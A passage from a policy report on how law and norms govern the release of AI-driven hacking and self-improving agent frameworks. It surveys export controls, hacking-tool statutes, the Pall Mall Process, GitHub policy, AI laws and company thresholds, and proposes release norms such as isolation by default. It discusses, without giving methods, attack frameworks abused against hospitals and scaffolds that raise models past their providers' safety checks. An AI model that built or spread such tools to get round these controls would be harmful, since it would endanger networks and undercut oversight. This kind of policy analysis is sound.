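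The United States proposed its own version in 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) reports that the proposal drew almost 300 public comments. Many commenters argued that the definitions were too broad and that the rule could cripple legitimate research. Symantec and FireEye, which sold security software, pointed out that their own products also change how other programs run. According to Hinck, a researcher might have needed a licence to send an exploit abroad, or even to show it to a foreign colleague.

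The US government withdrew the draft and asked the other members to change the wording. They refused in 2016 but agreed in December 2017. The new text covers software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than any software that communicates with it. It exempts technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and software that only delivers basic updates. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the first agreement, and Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022) describe the final version that followed in May.

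Even the original wording of the Wassenaar controls did not restrict most published code. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) gives Metasploit as an example of a tool that might have needed a licence. That concern was reasonable for the paid edition but probably not for the free one, because software in the public domain is exempt, as Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* points out. The American rule also exempts published software. inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* still considers this exception solid, though unclear for AI.

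The exception covers only published tools, so a team that sends its framework privately to ten vetted defenders in different countries could need a licence that it wouldn't need if it put the framework online for everyone. The control wouldn't apply to Tuner, which wasn't designed to operate intrusion software, but it might apply to Seeker. The American rule lets developers send such tools to most countries without a licence, unless they have reason to know that somebody will use them on a system without its owner's permission. Seeker's developers would probably be allowed to send most of their copies, but they would need a lawyer to confirm this. A rule meant to slow the spread of such tools shouldn't make it harder to share them carefully than to publish them.

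Export controls seem to have worked better against companies that sell spyware. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, credits controls and sanctions with significant results against these companies, but adds that authorities need scarce technical skills to police software sent electronically. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) also mentions a lack of guidance for national authorities. Even a control without the exception for published code would be hard to enforce against someone who publishes ARTEX under a false name, because that person, unlike a spyware company, has no customers, no contracts and nothing to lose.

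### Laws against supplying hacking tools

Criminal law can apply to software that is given away as well as software that is sold. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to make or supply a program intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Taken literally, the part about belief could cover Metasploit, since it is well known that some of its users are criminals. Under their guidance, British prosecutors avoid this by considering whether the developer made the program solely for crime and whether many people use it legitimately. A general programming agent should easily pass this test.

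The legal risk grows once a developer learns of misuse. Suppose a British team had published ARTEX and then read that attackers were using it against hospitals. Each new download from the official page would be harder to defend, because the team could no longer claim to believe that misuse was unlikely. Keeping a safer official version online may still be best for honest users, but the team should take legal advice first.

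Section 202c of Germany's criminal code covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Security professionals feared that it would outlaw their ordinary tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court turned down complaints about the law from a security entrepreneur, a university lecturer and a Linux user. It reasoned that the law didn't threaten them, because the developer must have made the program with crime in mind, and a program's suitability for crime isn't enough.

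These laws are useful against people who build tools for criminals. No well-known conviction under either law seems to involve someone who openly published a legitimate testing tool, so the laws probably have little effect on careless releases. They also don't cover accidents, because both depend on what the developer intended or believed.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools. It is best known for its work on spyware, but it also covers vulnerability research and exploit development, according to Cyber Exchange's *NCSC invite cyber industry to share views*.

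*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) defines proliferation as uncontrolled dissemination that greatly increases access to such tools and the potential for misuse. This fits what happened with ARTEX well. But most of the code's measures are designed for tools that are sold, such as licensing exports to a specific customer and no longer buying from irresponsible companies. A free framework has no customers to check, and its developers may have no government contracts to lose.

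The process added guidelines for companies on 11 November 2026. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 governments endorsed them at a conference attended by 43 countries. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. The guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalties.

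Some human rights groups wanted the industry guidelines to go further. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) quotes a lawyer from Access Now, a digital rights group, who had argued for mandatory kill switches that can disable a tool remotely. This makes sense for spyware that runs through its seller's servers. But in an open framework, anyone could delete the switch, and an intruder who took control of the switch could shut down every honest user's copy.

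It is too early to judge the guidelines for companies, but the code for governments has shown little effect after more than a year. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), by the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, found little evidence that any signatory had changed its behaviour. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of the signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. This doesn't prove that these governments are ignoring the code, since it allows lawful sales. However, Starks also quotes Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a research institute, who sees no clear way to track what countries are doing.

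Researchers worry about the code's suggestion that governments explore controls on researchers who work for them under contract. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that such controls could lead to restrictive licensing. This could affect releases like those from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose seven finalists received government money and published their systems.

### GitHub's rules for dangerous code

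In March 2021 a researcher posted exploit code on GitHub for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's email servers that attackers were already using. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code. Tenable argues in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal hurt defenders, who could no longer study the code there, while attacks continued on a large scale. Tenable sells security products, but its point is sound because the attackers didn't need GitHub's copy.

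GitHub then proposed new rules, which its *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) presents as a way to make its expectations clearer. According to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021), the draft would have let GitHub restrict or remove legitimate research code that attackers were abusing. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub’s Proposed Policy Updates* says the draft tried to separate "actively harmful content" from code that is only hosted on the site for research. The distinction is hard to apply because the same file can be both hosted for research and actively harmful.

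The final version of GitHub's policy, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), explicitly permits code useful for both attack and defence. It also suggests that projects provide a contact for complaints. According to The Hacker News (2021), GitHub may put code behind a login when abuse is widespread, and remove it as a last resort.

GitHub's policy still bans using the site to directly support an attack, for example by delivering malicious programs or controlling hacked computers. GitHub assumes that people who publish security tools mean well. The ban hardly affects AI attack frameworks, because someone who downloads ARTEX once and runs it on a rented server isn't using GitHub to attack anybody.

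GitHub seems to have left ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI up. Their owners removed the originals themselves, and users were still forking the English translation of ARTEX on GitHub in late November, more than a week after the FBI had warned about the tool. Removing the translation by then would probably have achieved little, because so many copies existed elsewhere, and would have made the tool harder for defenders to study.

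Of the existing rules, platform policy applies most directly to published frameworks, including self-improving ones. Besides removing projects, GitHub could, for example, show a warning on forks of projects that the original developer has withdrawn because of abuse. This would help honest users, who might otherwise install a backdoored copy.

### AI laws and company thresholds

Most AI rules apply to whoever trains or provides a model. The table shows how these rules affect a team that publishes only a scaffold.

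| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Does it cover a free scaffold without a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | Providing a general-purpose AI model | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for systems | Providing an AI system, with most duties for listed high-risk uses | Mostly exempt under an open-source licence |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Supplying software commercially in the EU | Only if the release is part of a business |
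| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developing a very large model | No |
| Safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Each company's own models and some of its agents | No, if outsiders publish it |

The EU AI Act's introductory text addresses self-improvement, listing models that train other models, along with hacking ability, among the risks of the most powerful models. But the resulting duties fall on the model's provider. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Changing the scaffold involves no training, so the changes behind the Darwin agent's gains would not count toward that threshold.

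The exemption for open-source systems depends on the licence. The Darwin repository's front page showed no licence in August, and HyperAgents' licence forbids commercial use, so neither clearly qualifies. A separate exclusion for systems that serve only scientific research probably covers both as long as only researchers use them. A team that adds a non-commercial clause as a precaution may not realise that it is giving up the open-source exemption.

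**The Cyber Resilience Act** is more relevant to scaffolds because it covers software in general. Most of its duties apply from December 2027. They include shipping products with secure default settings and limiting the harm a product does to other people's networks and services. These duties would suit a self-improving agent well. But the Act exempts free software that is not supplied as part of a business, so it would cover a company that sells a framework but not a university group that gives one away.

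**American law.** California's training-compute threshold is far above anything in the published self-improvement research. Mendel's Polyglot run used eight H100 processors for 40 hours. Even if they had run at their theoretical top speed and all of that computation had counted as training, it would have been about 1/88,000 of the threshold. No federal statute seems to require a test or a licence before someone publishes an agent framework. The federal government used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but that order worked because Anthropic hosted the model and could switch it off.

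**Company thresholds** address the subject most directly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework lists AI self-improvement as a separate danger. A model reaches the "high" level when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and the "critical" level when it can fully automate AI research.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared when three companies retest their models. Google DeepMind retests after each round of further training, and Anthropic after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. A Darwin run took about two weeks, so a dozen could fit into those six months. OpenAI's framework is broader because it also covers any agent that greatly advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. But someone at OpenAI has to decide that an agent qualifies, and a scaffold rewriting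 itself doesn't automatically trigger a check.

None of these frameworks binds outsiders, but they could still affect a release. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower limit on what a model can do because scaffolds keep improving, and a newly published scaffold might push an existing model past the capability level at which its provider judged it safe. A team that finds such a jump in its own tests should tell the provider before publishing.

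### Five proposed norms for releases

A norm could fill some of these gaps without a new law. Most of the following ideas have already been tried in some form.

An **impact statement** would describe who could misuse the framework, how it compares with the best free alternative, and which safeguards come with it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required a broader impact statement with every paper in 2020 and switched to a checklist in 2021. People may write such statements just to satisfy a reviewer. The Mendel paper's statement, for example, warns about missing isolation but doesn't identify any code that preserves it. An impact statement would be more useful if it had to include results that a stranger could reproduce, such as what happens when the framework runs without a container.

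**Isolation by default** has the strongest case. It prevents accidents, even though users may remove it or release forks without it, and it barely inconveniences honest users if the framework includes a relay to the AI model. The Darwin team planned it for their own release, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require something similar of companies.

Moore's objection to partial disclosure also applies to **advance access for defenders**, and the early leak of Claude Mythos Preview supports his objection. Small projects may also never be given access. Despite these problems, Project Glasswing helped its members find thousands of serious flaws. A small team can't match that scale, but it could give the maintainers of a few widely used programs a month of advance access to its tool. It should ask them first, because overloaded maintainers may not want another source of reports.

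**Publishing the method before the packaged tool** lets other researchers examine the idea before most casual users can use it. Litvak's doubts about publishing complete remote-control tools also support this approach. However, the delay for casual users is getting shorter as coding agents improve. Nobody can fully check the results without the code, so a false claim could also go unnoticed for longer. A team could reduce that risk by giving the code to a few independent reviewers, though sharing it with reviewers abroad might bring it under export controls.

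**Shared abuse reporting** is the least developed of the five. A model provider sees the requests, a hosting company sees the server, and a victim sees the break-in, but each may lack the information the others have. In the Hermes case, OpenAI disabled an account while the operator continued using DeepSeek's service. A shared channel might have let DeepSeek act too, if it had wanted to. Someone would have to check the reports, since a competitor could invent some and volunteers could be overwhelmed by them, as curl's were. A modest version could start with a standard form for recording the time, the affected system and the logs.

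### The case against any new norm

Opponents of restricting publication have a good historical argument. SC Media reports an expert's view that the 2015 export rule would have hurt legitimate researchers more than criminals, who would ignore it. The removal of the ProxyLogon code had a similar problem. A restriction on publishing frameworks could repeat this mistake by limiting honest researchers while people like ARTEX's distributors ignored it.

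This argument is strong against bans but weak against safe defaults. Isolation by default takes nothing away from defenders, and because it mainly prevents accidents, it works even if criminals ignore it.

The compliance burden is a more serious objection for small teams. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that each export licence application takes 29.6 minutes. It counted 120 shipments in 2020 of already listed items that would need a licence under the new rule, which comes to about 60 hours of paperwork in total. The estimate leaves out the time a developer needs to work out whether the rule applies. A PhD student without a large company's lawyers may decide not to publish.

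The burden on a team should therefore depend on what its framework can do. A team whose framework scores about the same as the best free one on practice hacking tasks could provide isolation and a one-page statement, which might take a few days. Only a team with a large lead would need to give advance access or delay release. Every team would still have to run the comparison, which can cost thousands of dollars, so a funder or a public institute such as AISI could run it for small groups for free.

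People also need a reason to follow a norm. Funders can give them one by setting conditions before the work starts. DARPA got its finalists to publish their systems, and it could also have required each release to include a spending limit and a working container.
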